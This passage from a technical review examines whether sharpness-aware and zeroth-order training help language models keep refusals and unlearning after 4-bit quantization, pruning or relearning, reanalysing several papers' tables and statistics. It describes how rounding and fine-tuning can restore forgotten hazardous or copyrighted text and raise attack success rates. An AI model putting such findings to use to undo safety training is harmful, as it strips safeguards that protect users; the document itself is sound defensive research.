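where $K$ limits how fast the curvature can change along the way. For a length of 180, $\lVert\Delta\rVert^3/6$ is about a million. Guaranteeing that the neglected terms stay below 0.1 would require a $K$ of about one ten-millionth. The sixfold growth in Kaya's experiments suggests that some of these terms already matter at 4 bits or just beyond.

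In practice, the second-order approximation can work much better than this bound implies. Malinovskii and colleagues accurately predicted the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B compressed to between 3 and 8 bits, but their predictions failed at lower precision. In the example, pruning half the weights produces a relative squared error between those of 2-bit and 3-bit round-to-nearest, so the approximation may already fail there. Accurate predictions for ordinary text also don't show that the approximation works for refusals.

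The assumption that errors are independent is also weak. *Low-Bit Recurrent States in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) tested it by simulation for recurrent states, which some models carry from one token to the next. At 3 to 5 bits, the output error was between 0.17 and 2.4 times what independent errors of variance $s^2/12$ would produce. From 6 bits upwards, it was within 20% of that value. Recurrent states accumulate errors over time in a way that weights do not, so these figures don't transfer directly to weights, but they are a reason to be cautious about the formula at 4 bits.

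Finally, trained language models are not exactly at a minimum, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they keep a small gradient and have negative curvature in some directions. Negative curvatures reduce the trace, so the trace can be small because large positive and negative curvatures cancel. An error that lay disproportionately along the directions of positive curvature would then increase the loss far more than the average predicts.

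A developer can avoid several of these assumptions by measuring the damage from an actual compression error. Once a quantizer has run, $\Delta$ is known. One gradient of the safety loss gives $g\cdot\Delta$, and a second calculation, which takes about as much compute as another training step, gives $\Delta^{\top}H\Delta$ without constructing the full Hessian. Comparing $g\cdot\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top}H\Delta$ with the measured change in loss would show how much the expansion misses. Repeating the calculation on prompts outside the training set would show whether slope or curvature contributes more to the damage on those prompts.

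## Refinement by random perturbation, tested at 4 bits

In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu and colleagues train against weight perturbations that resemble rounding errors more closely than SAM's do. They give a chat model ordinary safety training, then take ten more steps using random perturbations. They also count harmful replies after rounding the model's weights to 4 bits, which Yang and colleagues did not do for ShaPO.

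### The two-point step

Ordinary training computes the gradient by working backwards through the network. A zeroth-order method needs only values of the loss. It draws a random vector $v$, with one standard Gaussian entry per weight, and evaluates the safety loss on either side of the current weights:

$$\hat g = \frac{L(\theta+\beta v) - L(\theta-\beta v)}{2\beta}\,v, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\hat g$$

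The fraction estimates the slope of the loss along $v$, and $\beta$ sets how far the two test points are from $\theta$. Suppose $\beta = 0.001$ and the loss is 0.0502 at $\theta+\beta v$ and 0.0500 at $\theta-\beta v$. The estimated slope is 0.1, so a learning rate of 0.01 moves the weights by $-0.001v$ to $\theta-\beta v$, which happens to be the test point with the lower loss.

A single step follows an arbitrary direction, but the steps have a meaningful average. Let $L_\beta(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[L(\theta+\beta v)]$ be the mean loss over a Gaussian cloud of models centred on $\theta$. Moving $\theta$ moves the centre of the cloud, and differentiating the Gaussian density with respect to its centre brings out a factor of $v/\beta$:

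$$\nabla L_\beta(\theta) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta+\beta v)\,v\big] = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{L(\theta+\beta v)-L(\theta-\beta v)}{2\beta}\,v\right]$$

The two expectations are equal because $v$ and $-v$ are equally likely, so on average the two-point step descends $L_\beta$ rather than $L$.

### Averaged loss and worst-case loss

SAM minimizes the highest loss near the model, while the two-point step minimizes the mean. *Revisiting Random Weight Perturbation for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2024) uses this difference to divide the methods for finding flat minima into two families. In *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) show that for small $\beta$, the averaged loss is the ordinary loss plus $\beta^2/2$ times the trace of the Hessian. This trace also sets the expected damage from random rounding.

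In practice the two families overlap. In *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, Wen, Ma and Li (2022) proved that SAM with a very small radius and learning rate lowers the largest curvature when each gradient covers the whole training set, but the trace when each gradient comes from a single example. Most developers use batch sizes in between, which these proofs don't cover.

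The random shifts can also be about as large as rounding errors. Over 8 billion weights, a shift of $\beta v$ with $\beta = 0.001$ has a length of about 89. Liu and colleagues list values of $\beta$ from 0.0001 to 0.003, which give lengths from 9 to 270, compared with about 180 for the 4-bit rounding error in the worked example. The actual size is unclear, though, because their algorithm multiplies the estimate by the number of weights it perturbs, which is correct for directions of length 1 but not for Gaussian ones. If their code used directions of length 1, the shifts were at most 0.003 long, far shorter than SAM's.

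The drawback is that two-point steps reduce the loss slowly. On a loss with constant curvature, their best learning rate is about $1/\text{tr}(H)$, since beyond that the added random error outweighs the further reduction in loss. For an ordinary step along the most curved direction, the best rate is $1/\lambda_{\max}$. With a trace of 10,000 and a largest curvature of 10, a step in one random direction therefore lowers the loss about a thousandth as much as an ordinary step. This is why Liu and colleagues use zeroth-order steps only to refine a model that ordinary training has already made safe. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (2025) had earlier combined the two kinds of step to make models forget unwanted material.

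There is little evidence that zeroth-order training gives flatter language models than ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues proved that it reaches the flattest minimum of a convex loss, but a language model's loss isn't convex. The number of steps in their guarantee also grows with the fourth power of the number of weights, which is about $4 \times 10^{39}$ for 8 billion weights. Zeroth-order training did find flatter solutions in their simple linear classifiers. When they fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a text model with 355 million weights, both methods reduced the trace, but ordinary gradient descent usually ended with a smaller trace.

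### From safety training to refinement

Liu and colleagues start from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refuses most harmful requests, and train it for 100 ordinary steps on 800 examples from a safety dataset. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) built that dataset by having a model without safety training write harmful requests and replies, then removing examples whose wording was too close to the standard requests in HarmBench, which Liu and colleagues use for testing.

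The next stage looks for layers where damage to the weights does most harm to refusals. For each layer $l$, Liu and colleagues measure how much the safety loss rises when they add Gaussian noise to that layer alone, and how much it rises when they quantize that layer alone. The layer's score is

$$S(l) = S_{\text{noise}}(l) + \lambda\,S_{\text{quant}}(l)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight on quantization. In Llama, the four highest-scoring layers were 12, 24, 29 and 31. The last stage takes ten zeroth-order steps, with the entries of $v$ set to zero outside those layers, and adds about 13% to the training time. Each step uses eight samples, so the whole refinement tries at most 80 random directions. By the rough estimate above, 80 directions achieve less than a tenth of what one good ordinary step could.

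A theorem in the paper supports taking even a single refinement step. It concerns the gap $L_\rho(\theta) - L(\theta)$, the average rise in the loss under random noise of size $\rho$ per weight. If ordinary training has ended exactly where the gradient of $L$ is zero, a small step down the gradient of $L_\rho$ lowers $L_\rho$ in proportion to the step's size but can lower $L$ only in proportion to the square of that size, so the gap shrinks.

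The theorem says little about the actual experiment. A hundred training steps are unlikely to end at a gradient of exactly zero, and the theorem's limit on the learning rate is extremely tight:

$$\eta < \frac{1}{h}\cdot\frac{G^2}{G^2 + 128\,n\,\beta^2 M^4}$$

Here $h$ bounds the curvature, $G$ is the length of the gradient of $L_\rho$, $n$ is the number of weights and $M$ bounds the slope of the loss. The lowest learning rate that Liu and colleagues list for this refinement is 0.005. At that rate, even with $G = M = 1$ and $\beta = 0.001$, refining all 8 billion weights would require a curvature below 0.0002 everywhere. Yang and colleagues measured curvatures of 6 or more on a model of the same size, though with a different loss.

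### Llama's refusals after rounding

The table gives each model's ASR after rounding, as measured by HarmBench's classifier, a second classifier (Llama Guard 3), and the search for refusal phrases.

| Training | W4A16, HarmBench | W4A16, Llama Guard | W4A16, phrases | W4A4, HarmBench | W4A4, Llama Guard | W4A4, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% | 25.7% | 37.0% | 41.3% |
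| 100 ordinary steps | 9.0% | 8.3% | 13.7% | 14.7% | 25.0% | 31.7% |
| Then refinement of four layers | 9.0% | 7.3% | 10.0% | 12.3% | 17.7% | 27.3% |
| Then refinement of all layers | 6.7% | 5.7% | 8.3% | 14.0% | 19.7% | 33.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from the ordinary safety training. At W4A16, it accounts for the entire drop in ASR between the original model and the layer-selected one under the HarmBench judge, about 90% of it under Llama Guard and about 70% under the phrase search. It also made the model less sensitive to W4A16 rounding, which afterwards raised the ASR by 2.3, 2.7 and 6.3 percentage points under the three judges, instead of about ten. The 100 steps of safety training don't explicitly reward a flat loss, so the lower sensitivity may come from wider margins between refusals and harmful replies.

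The last three rows of the table differ by small numbers of prompts. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 400 text requests, of which 100 ask for copyrighted text and need a special judge that compares hashes. Liu and colleagues use the other 300, and their rates fit that number. A few rates are multiples of 1/600 or 1/900, presumably because they average two or three runs. At W4A16, refining four layers left the number of harmful replies at 27 under the HarmBench judge, and lowered it from 25 to 22 under Llama Guard and from 41 to 30 under the phrase search.

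Kaya's experiments give an idea of how many labels can change by accident. Rounding to 8 bits changed the judge's label on 3% to 10% of prompts, even though it did not significantly change the overall rates. Rounding to 4 bits changed it on 8% to 18.5%. If 30 of 300 labels flip at random, the net change has a standard deviation of about 5.5 prompts. A drop from 41 to 30 is then about twice the standard deviation, and a drop from 25 to 22 is well within it.

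The strongest result for refinement is at W4A4, where harmful replies under Llama Guard fell from 75 to 53. Even if 54 labels flipped at random, the standard deviation of the change would be 7.3 prompts, so a drop of 22 would be unusual. The count also fell under the other two judges, by 7 and 13 prompts.

### Whether choosing layers helps

Liu and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that refinement works better when it concentrates on the layers with the highest scores. At W4A4, refining the four chosen layers did better than refining all the layers under every judge. At W4A16 it did worse, giving 27, 22 and 30 harmful replies under the three judges, compared with 20, 17 and 25 for all the layers.

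They argue for their scores with a different comparison, against layers chosen by two pruning methods, SNIP and Wanda. Refining the layers chosen by their scores gave the lowest ASR under the HarmBench judge at both W4A16 and W4A4. However, at W4A16, refining the layers that SNIP or Wanda picked led to more harmful replies under that judge (34 and 41, respectively) than no refinement (27), even though two of Wanda's four layers were also among theirs.

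The rest of the data suggests that these gaps have little to do with which layers matter for safety:

| Layers refined | Perplexity, uncompressed | Perplexity, noisy weights | ASR, noisy weights | ASR, W4A16 | ASR, W4A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 to 16 (SNIP) | 9.4227 | 21.5331 | 10.7% | 11.3% | 16.7% |
| 28 to 31 (Wanda) | 9.4228 | 21.5335 | 10.7% | 13.7% | 19.3% |
| 12, 24, 29, 31 (their scores) | 9.4229 | 21.5337 | 10.7% | 9.0% | 12.3% |

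The three models differ clearly only after rounding. Before rounding, their perplexities agree to within 0.0002, and they have the same ASR under noise strong enough to double the perplexity.

Rounding can magnify a tiny difference between models. In the worked example, the 4-bit levels are about 0.007 apart. If refinement shifts every weight by 0.00001, roughly one weight in 700, or over 11 million in total, crosses the midpoint between two levels, and its rounded value changes by a full 0.007. A refinement less than 1 unit long thus becomes a difference of about 24 units between the rounded models. In effect, each refined model gets a somewhat different rounding error, which in Kaya's experiments was enough to move refusal rates by several percentage points. The 14-prompt gap between 9.0% and 13.7% is about that size.

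### Little sign of a flatter loss

Refining all the layers produced no sign of better refusals under random weight noise. Such an improvement should be the clearest sign that refinement had flattened the safety loss around the model, because the averaged loss measures safety under this noise. At the noise level in the table above, ASR was the same before and after refinement under all three judges, and perplexity moved from 21.7101 to 21.7099. With half as much noise, the largest change in ASR under any judge was equivalent to about a third of a prompt, averaged over repeated runs.

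The layer-selected version gave 32 harmful replies under the HarmBench judge instead of 36, but this small gain may not come from the choice of layers. All three choices gave 32 and raised the uncompressed perplexity by 0.016, which suggests a cause the runs had in common, possibly the 16-bit format of the saved weights, which is listed in the settings only for these runs. The main results also give an ASR of 15.6% under the phrase search for the layer-selected model, while the appendix gives 17.3% for the same model at the same noise level. That difference of about five prompts is larger than the apparent gain of four replies.

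The tests with activation noise give more support to refinement. Refining all of Llama's layers lowered the ASR at four noise levels under all three judges, mostly by about one percentage point. The twelve results are not independent, since the judges read the same replies, but their agreement is some evidence of a small effect. This effect doesn't obviously come from a flatter loss in weight space.

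The choice of settings could also have made the result look better by chance. Liu and colleagues list 20 combinations of settings for refining all the layers (four learning rates and five values of $\beta$) and don't explain how they chose among them. If they chose by the ASR on the test prompts, luck alone could produce a good result. With a standard deviation of 5.5 prompts, the best of 20 equally good models would typically beat the average by about ten prompts, more than the drop from 27 to 20 at W4A16.

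### Qwen2-7B-Instruct

The experiments on a second model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, can't show much repair of rounding damage because W4A16 rounding did little damage. The original model's ASR went from 29.7% to 27.7% under the HarmBench judge, from 30.7% to 28.3% under Llama Guard, and stayed at 33.3% under the phrase search. Ordinary safety training again made the largest difference:

| Qwen2 at W4A16 | HarmBench | Llama Guard | Phrases |
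|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.7% | 28.3% | 33.3% |
| 100 ordinary steps | 8.7% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Then refinement of three layers | 8.3% | 7.3% | 8.0% |
| Then refinement of all layers | 7.7% | 7.7% | 10.0% |

Both kinds of refinement lowered the ASR under every judge, by 1 to 11 prompts. This consistency is some evidence that refinement helps, although five of the six drops are five prompts or fewer.

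Qwen2's W4A4 results are not useful for measuring refusals. Rounding the activations to 4 bits raised the original model's perplexity from 7.6 to 3,232, so it could no longer write sensible text. The phrase search found no refusals and scored the ASR at 100%. The HarmBench judge found no harmful replies and scored it at 0%, while Llama Guard gave 72.3%. Refinement after safety training reduced the perplexity from 3,801 to 2,887, but the model was still unusable.

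### Ten more ordinary steps

The refined model has had ten more training steps, which might explain its lower ASR. Liu and colleagues therefore compare 110 ordinary steps with 100 ordinary steps followed by ten zeroth-order ones. The model trained with zeroth-order steps has a lower ASR, averaged over the three judges, under quantization, weight noise and activation noise.

Comparing ten zeroth-order steps with ten ordinary steps rules out the number of steps as an explanation, but chance differences in rounding could still explain the result. The two kinds of steps produce different weights, which then round differently. They may also move the model by very different distances. The refined model is nearly the same as the 100-step model before rounding, so the plot may mainly compare stopping at 100 steps with continuing to 110.

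Repeating the training with different random seeds would help, because the seed alone can change the results considerably. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), fine-tuning the same small Llama model on the same data gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. That experiment used ordinary instructions and sampled replies at random, so safety training might vary less between seeds.

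An even better control would replace each zeroth-order step with a random step of the same length, chosen without using the loss. If those models refused just as well after rounding, the gain would not depend on the averaged loss.

Liu and colleagues do not compare their method with SAM or measure the curvature before and after refinement. They also do not test a pruned model, since they use SNIP and Wanda only to choose layers. Their results therefore don't show whether averaging over random shifts protects refusals better than training against the worst one. Zhang and colleagues point out that the averaged loss can be minimized more simply by computing an ordinary gradient at randomly shifted weights, $\nabla L(\theta+\beta v)$, and applying it at $\theta$. This is SAM's update with a random shift in place of the worst one, so running both with the same data and number of steps would compare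 the two objectives directly.

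## Evidence from flattening the loss used to make models forget

Unlearning trains an existing model to forget chosen text or knowledge while keeping its other abilities. It is a useful test for refusal training because both add a narrow behaviour to an already capable model, and later changes to the weights can undo either one.

Unlearning researchers have also made two comparisons that are missing for refusals. They have run SAM and random shifts on the same task, and they have rounded SAM-trained models to 4 bits with a real quantizer. Unlearning usually involves a forget set of material to remove and a retain set of material the model should still know.

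### SAM against relearning

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, applied the worst case to the forget loss alone:

$$\min_\theta \Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho} \ell_f(\theta+\delta) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta)\Big]$$

Here $\ell_f$ is the forget loss, which falls as the model forgets, and $\ell_r$ is the ordinary loss on the retain set. The objective has the same form as the combined safety objective, with forgetting in place of refusal. The main forget loss was negative preference optimization (NPO), a variant of DPO that uses only rejected replies. The radius $\rho$ was 0.01.

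They used it to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B, a chat model, and tested the result with multiple-choice questions from the WMDP benchmark. They then tried to bring the knowledge back by fine-tuning the model on a few examples from the forget set. The table shows accuracy, where guessing would score 25% and lower is better. Each figure after relearning is an average over five random choices of examples.

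| Training | Before relearning | 20 examples | 40 examples | 60 examples | 20 examples, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 43% | 61% | 63% | 63% |
| With SAM | 26% | 30% | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| With random shifts | 26% | 35% | 50% | 59% | 58% |
| With a slope penalty | 27% | 39% | 56% | 57% | 57% |
| With a curvature penalty | 25% | 38% | 56% | 57% | 48% |
| With weight averaging | 26% | 31% | 55% | 60% | 57% |

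The slope penalty adds $\rho\lVert\nabla\ell_f\rVert$ to the loss, the curvature penalty penalizes changes in the gradient after a small step in the gradient's direction, and weight averaging combines copies of the model saved during training. All five methods slowed relearning, and SAM did best or tied for best in every test. But none stopped it. With 60 examples, the SAM-trained model had regained most of what the plain NPO model regained.

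SAM's advantage over random weight shifts may not carry over to compression. Relearning moves the weights in a direction that increases the forget loss, as SAM's shifts do, but the rounding used in compression does not.

The size of the radius also affected relearning. When Fan and colleagues removed the text of the Harry Potter books from another 7-billion-weight model with plain NPO, relearning raised its score for reproducing the text from 0 to 67.5. With SAM, the score rose to 58.4 at $\rho = 0.01$ and 53.0 at $\rho = 0.1$. Both SAM models scored 0 before relearning, although Fan and colleagues say that the larger radius interferes with forgetting. The score for retained knowledge was lower at the larger radius, at 23.9 compared with 35.5.

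They also plotted the forget loss along two random directions in weight space and found it much smoother after SAM. Two directions out of billions would almost certainly miss the steepest one, so the plots don't show that worst-case sharpness is low. The plots are better evidence about typical directions, which matter more for rounding.

SAM did slightly worse than plain NPO in an independent test. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) removed hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3.1-8B, stopping each method once it had changed the model's predictions on ordinary text by a fixed amount. After relearning, the average probability of the correct answers was 15.6% with SAM, 14.8% with plain NPO and 16.8% for a model that had never unlearned anything. This is a weak test of SAM because plain NPO had only lowered the probability from 16.0% to 13.7% before relearning, so there was little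 forgetting for SAM to preserve. Sondej and colleagues also ran SAM with settings tuned for plain NPO.

Their own method reached 3.8% by avoiding updates in the directions that the forget set shares with ordinary text. Relearning mostly uses those same directions, so where in the network a behaviour is stored may matter more than how flat its loss is.

### Suppressing a behaviour instead of knowledge

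Refusal is a behaviour, so the closest parallel is work on unlearning another behaviour, the tendency of image-describing models to mention objects that aren't there. In *Beyond Superficial Unlearning*, Fang, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained two such models to stop, and applied SAM only to the loss term that suppresses the invented objects.

On LLaVA-v1.5-7B, 49.4% of captions originally mentioned an invented object. Ordinary unlearning cut this to 41.8%, but relearning on 140 samples brought it back to 48.9%. Unlearning with SAM cut the rate to 34.4%, and it was 34.6% after relearning. Relearning raised the rate more on mPLUG-Owl-7B, from 37.3% to 45.8% with SAM and from 43.6% to 59.1% without it.

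SAM had little effect on caption quality. It suppressed the inventing of objects more strongly from the start, so some of the suppression's durability could come from that larger margin rather than from a flatter loss. The same ambiguity affects Yang and colleagues' comparison of refusal-trained models.

### Simpler optimizers and real 4-bit rounding

*Downgrade to Upgrade* finds that forgetting is often more durable when the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, is cruder. The standard optimizer, Adam, scales each weight's step using a running record of its gradients. Two simplified versions, signSGD and signAdam, keep only the sign of each step. Zeroth-order training uses the two-point estimates that Liu and colleagues later used for refusals. A hybrid alternates blocks of Adam steps with blocks of zeroth-order steps.

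The main experiments used two 7-billion-weight models, one trained on the Harry Potter books and one on BBC news articles. Each model unlearned its text with NPO or with GradDiff, which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. GPTQ then rounded the weights to 4 bits. The table gives the score for reproducing the forgotten text after rounding, so lower is better:

| Training | Books, NPO | Books, GradDiff | News, NPO | News, GradDiff |
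|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 85.3 | 85.3 | 34.2 | 34.2 |
| Adam | 48.5 | 60.5 | 34.0 | 26.2 |
| SAM | 30.0 | 13.4 | 19.5 | 28.3 |
| Random shifts | 34.5 | 0.6 | 29.5 | 25.9 |
| signSGD | 15.6 | 36.5 | 29.4 | 27.2 |
| signAdam | 30.7 | 23.9 | 14.4 | 11.8 |
| Zeroth-order | 16.2 | 11.5 | 17.3 | 16.7 |
| Hybrid | 0 | 0 | 8.4 | 19.0 |

Before rounding, every model unlearned with Adam, SAM, random shifts or a sign-based optimizer scored below 6, so rounding restored much of the forgotten text. For models unlearned on news articles with Adam and NPO, it restored essentially everything a 4-bit model could reproduce.

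SAM reduced the recovery in three of the four columns, which is direct evidence that applying SAM to a narrow loss can help the effect of that training survive a real quantizer. SAM's worst-case guarantee is unlikely to explain this, because Fan and colleagues tried radii from 0.001 to 0.1 on the same benchmark, while the 4-bit rounding error in the worked example had a length of about 180. SAM may have flattened the loss well beyond its radius, or moved the model to different weights for other reasons.

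The benefit was also uneven. With GradDiff on the books, SAM cut recovery from 60.5 to 13.4 and barely changed retained knowledge. With NPO on the same books, retained knowledge before rounding was lower with SAM (35.2) than with Adam (53.7). Random shifts did better than SAM in two columns and worse in the other two, so these results don't show that either kind of perturbation is better.

*Downgrade to Upgrade* explains the results for the cruder optimizers by arguing that training with noisy steps leads to solutions that tolerate noise. This makes sense for zeroth-order steps, which minimize the average loss over random shifts of the weights, but it is less convincing for sign-based steps. The paper compares reducing a gradient to its signs with a "denoiser" that maps shifted weights to the same values, but taking signs acts on the gradient, and the weights can still take any value.

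The hybrid's excellent scores on the books also need some caution. After NPO with the hybrid, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 28.4% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and from 37.3% to 23.5% on a set of science questions. Guessing would give about 25% on either test. Adam with NPO did almost as much damage, but with GradDiff the HellaSwag score was 41.7% after Adam and 30.8% after the hybrid. The hybrid's learning rates were also higher, up to five times Adam's maximum. Earlier work had found that a higher learning rate alone makes forgetting more resistant to quantization, so a flatter loss may not fully explain the hybrid's success.

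### Training through simulated rounding

A developer who knows that users will round the weights can put the rounding into training. Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, did this for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors. If $F$ is the ordinary loss on answers the model should forget, $R$ is the loss on answers it should retain and $Q(\theta)$ is the rounded model, they minimized

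$$-F(\theta) - \alpha\,F(Q(\theta)) + \lambda R(\theta)$$

The first term is gradient ascent, which makes the model worse at the answers it should forget. The second term makes the rounded model worse at them too. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so an ordinary gradient through it would be zero. Khan and Sohel therefore use the straight-through estimator, a standard workaround that computes the gradient at the rounded weights and applies it to the unrounded ones.

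SAM shifts the weights by an estimate of the worst error within a ball, whereas this method shifts them by the actual error $\Delta$ of one rounding scheme. The simulated error therefore has the right size and direction for that scheme, but the method doesn't specifically protect the model against other errors, such as those from pruning or a different quantizer.

The table shows accuracy on forgotten answers before and after simulated 4-bit rounding, and accuracy on retained answers before rounding:

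| Training | Forgotten | Forgotten, after rounding | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent ($\alpha = 0$) | 0.028 | 0.262 | 0.521 |
| $\alpha = 1$, $\lambda = 2$ | 0.275 | 0.060 | 0.317 |
| $\alpha = 1.5$, $\lambda = 2.5$ | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.045 |
| $\alpha = 3$, $\lambda = 4$ | 0.040 | 0.044 | 0.045 |
| $\alpha = 3$, $\lambda = 6$ | 0.307 | 0.046 | 0.314 |

After plain gradient ascent, rounding raised accuracy on the forgotten answers from 0.028 to 0.262. Training through the rounding held it near 0.04, but accuracy on retained answers fell from 0.52 to 0.045. The model was trivially stable under rounding because it answered almost nothing correctly. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports an even clearer case on the news articles, where gradient ascent without a retain loss scored 0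 on both forgotten and retained knowledge, before and after rounding.

None of the settings with a rounding term made the model forget selectively. In each, accuracy was nearly equal on the answers it was meant to forget and those it was meant to retain, whether both were about 0.04 or both about 0.3. In two of the settings, the model also forgot much better after rounding than before. At $\alpha = 1$, accuracy on the answers it was meant to forget was 0.275 before rounding and 0.060 after. A flat loss would give similar results before and after rounding, so this model had adapted to the rounding without its loss becoming flat.

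One of Khan and Sohel's runs meets all three conditions of a "trilemma" that they say no configuration satisfies: accuracy of at most 0.05 on forgotten answers before rounding, at most 0.05 on them after rounding, and at least 0.50 on retained answers. The run used SalUn, which concentrates unlearning on the weights with the most influence on the forget set, and scored 0.013 before rounding, 0.044 after and 0.564 on retained answers. The other two runs with the same settings narrowly missed, scoring 0.055 and 0.056 after rounding. These results suggest that the trade-off is a weakness of the new objective rather than a general limit.

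The recovery itself may also be specific to the simulation. The model consisted of a frozen 4-bit base and a small trained adapter in 16 bits, and the simulated rounding then disturbed those weights. When Khan and Sohel merged the adapter into the base and applied a real 4-bit format, NF4, accuracy on forgotten answers after gradient ascent fell from 0.070 to 0.014. They saw no recovery for two other unlearning methods either. (Lower accuracy could also mean that the format damaged the model in general.)

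Their simulated 8-bit rounding reduced accuracy on the answers the model was meant to forget to exactly zero for every method, including three that had never made the model forget and had scored near 0.6. They interpret this as evidence that 8-bit rounding is harmless, but such fine rounding should have left those three scores almost unchanged. The simulation used a single scale set by the largest weight, which may have rounded most of the smaller weights to zero.

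Real 4-bit rounding can still undo unlearning. In *Downgrade to Upgrade*, GPTQ brought back much of the forgotten text. But Sondej and colleagues found that after NPO, NF4 raised the probability of the forgotten biology answers only from 13.7% to 14.0%. The effect evidently varies with the material, the unlearning method and the quantizer.

### Whether flattening one behaviour damages others

Khan and Sohel conjecture that the collapse happens because the same weights control both what the model forgets and what it retains. Making the forget loss insensitive to rounding would then unavoidably disturb the retained answers. If refusals and helpful answers also share weights, flattening the safety loss could cause widespread over-refusal.

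They offer a proof in support. If unlearning must raise the forget loss by $M$ while moving the weights no further than $r$, the loss must have a slope of at least $M/r$ somewhere along the way. With a curvature of at most $h$, the slope where training ends is at least

$$\frac{M}{r} - h\,r$$

For $M = 5$ and $r = 0.5$, this is 10 if the loss has no curvature, but it drops to zero once $h$ reaches 20. A steep slope doesn't guarantee recovery, because rounding errors may not point in the direction of steepest descent.

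Wang and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion by treating unlearning as a compromise between two minima. A simplified version of their argument uses one weight $x$, a retain loss $\tfrac12 a x^2$ and a forget loss $\tfrac12 b(x-d)^2$, which is lowest where the model has forgotten. With weight $\lambda$ on the forget loss, training settles at

$$x^* = \frac{\lambda b\,d}{a+\lambda b}, \qquad \text{where the forget loss has slope } \frac{a b\,d}{a+\lambda b} \text{ in size}$$

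With all four constants equal to 1, the retain loss is 0.125 and the slope is 0.5. Reducing the forget loss's curvature $b$ to 0.25 lowers the retain loss to 0.02 and the slope to 0.2. In this model, flattening the forget loss improves both retention and resistance to small errors. The disagreement is about whether $b$ can change in a real network without the other constants changing too. If the same weights affect both losses, flattening one could also shift or steepen the other.

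Wang and colleagues try to avoid that conflict by simulating rounding only in rows of weights where the forget loss has high curvature relative to the retain loss, and by freezing layers that matter little for forgetting. On the news articles, after 4-bit rounding, NPO with a retain loss scored 51.4 on knowledge it was meant to forget and 48.2 on knowledge it was meant to retain, while their method scored 34.3 and 37.2. Their score for retained knowledge was 23% lower, a much smaller loss than the 91% in the *DurableUn* experiment, and was close to the 38.6 that plain NPO scored before rounding. The method reduced the trade-off but didn't remove it, because much of the knowledge it was meant to forget also remained.

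Another way to limit the damage is to stop pushing once the model has forgotten enough. Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, minimize the retain loss subject to the forget loss $F$ staying above a threshold $c$. A multiplier $m$ controls the pressure to forget:

$$m \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; m + \mu\,(c - F)\big)$$

With $\mu = 0.1$ and a threshold of 4, $m$ rises by 0.1 when $F$ is 3 and falls by 0.1 when $F$ is 5. If $m$ reaches zero, the model trains only on the knowledge it should keep until $F$ drops below the threshold again. Choi and colleagues combined this method with SAM on both losses. They also found that adding the threshold to existing methods made the models more useful on TOFU. They caution that robustness to weight shifts does not by itself protect against adversarial prompts or attempts to recover the forgotten knowledge.

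### What a test on refusals would need

Unlearning by gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, and a model can satisfy the objective by producing nonsense. Refusal training avoids both problems because it minimizes the NLL of a written refusal, which can't fall below zero and would be high for a broken model. However, it can produce a model that refuses everything, so an experiment would have to measure over-refusal before and after compression.

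The comparison should run ordinary training, SAM, random shifts and simulated rounding from the same starting model, with the same data and equally careful tuning. It should also use several random seeds and compare models with similar total weight changes and refusal margins, because a higher learning rate or a wider margin could make refusals more durable without a flatter loss.

Finally, the test should include compression methods that training did not simulate. A model trained with simulated round-to-nearest quantization might keep refusing under that method but fail under GPTQ or magnitude pruning. SAM would be worth its extra computation if its protection were weaker against any single method but more even across all of them.

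## Does a flat overall loss help a model survive quantization and pruning?

Most research on flatness and compression concerns the overall loss and measures perplexity or accuracy instead of refusals. Its results are still relevant to a flat safety loss, because if flattening the overall loss barely protects a model's general performance, there is less reason to expect that flattening the safety loss will protect its refusals.

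### Sharpness-aware optimizers under 4-bit rounding

The most direct test comes from *Sharpness-Aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues, October 2026). They continued training two small pretrained models, nanoGPT (124 million weights) and Pythia-70M (70 million), on educational web pages with each of 15 optimizers, then rounded the weights to 4 bits with AWQ. Each result is the average of three training runs.

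Their main interest was Muon, an optimizer that several developers have used to train large open-weight models. For each weight matrix, Muon takes a running sum of recent gradients and sets its nonzero singular values, which measure its strength in different directions, to 1. A sharpness-aware version called FP-SOMA builds its weight shift in a similar way:

$$E = \rho\;\text{orth}(G - \gamma V)$$

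Here $G$ is the current gradient, $V$ is its running average, $\gamma$ sets how much of that average to remove, and "orth" sets the singular values to 1. Making the singular values equal spreads the shift evenly over the directions in each matrix, so it resembles a rounding error a little more than ordinary SAM's shift does.

The table gives perplexity before and after rounding, and the percentage rise:

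| Optimizer | nanoGPT before | nanoGPT after | Rise | Pythia-70M before | Pythia-70M after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 22.96 | 23.87 | 3.98% | 33.60 | 37.28 | 10.96% |
| Muon with random shifts | 22.96 | 23.87 | 3.98% | 33.61 | 37.34 | 11.13% |
| FP-SOMA | 23.07 | 23.86 | 3.42% | 33.65 | 37.08 | 10.20% |
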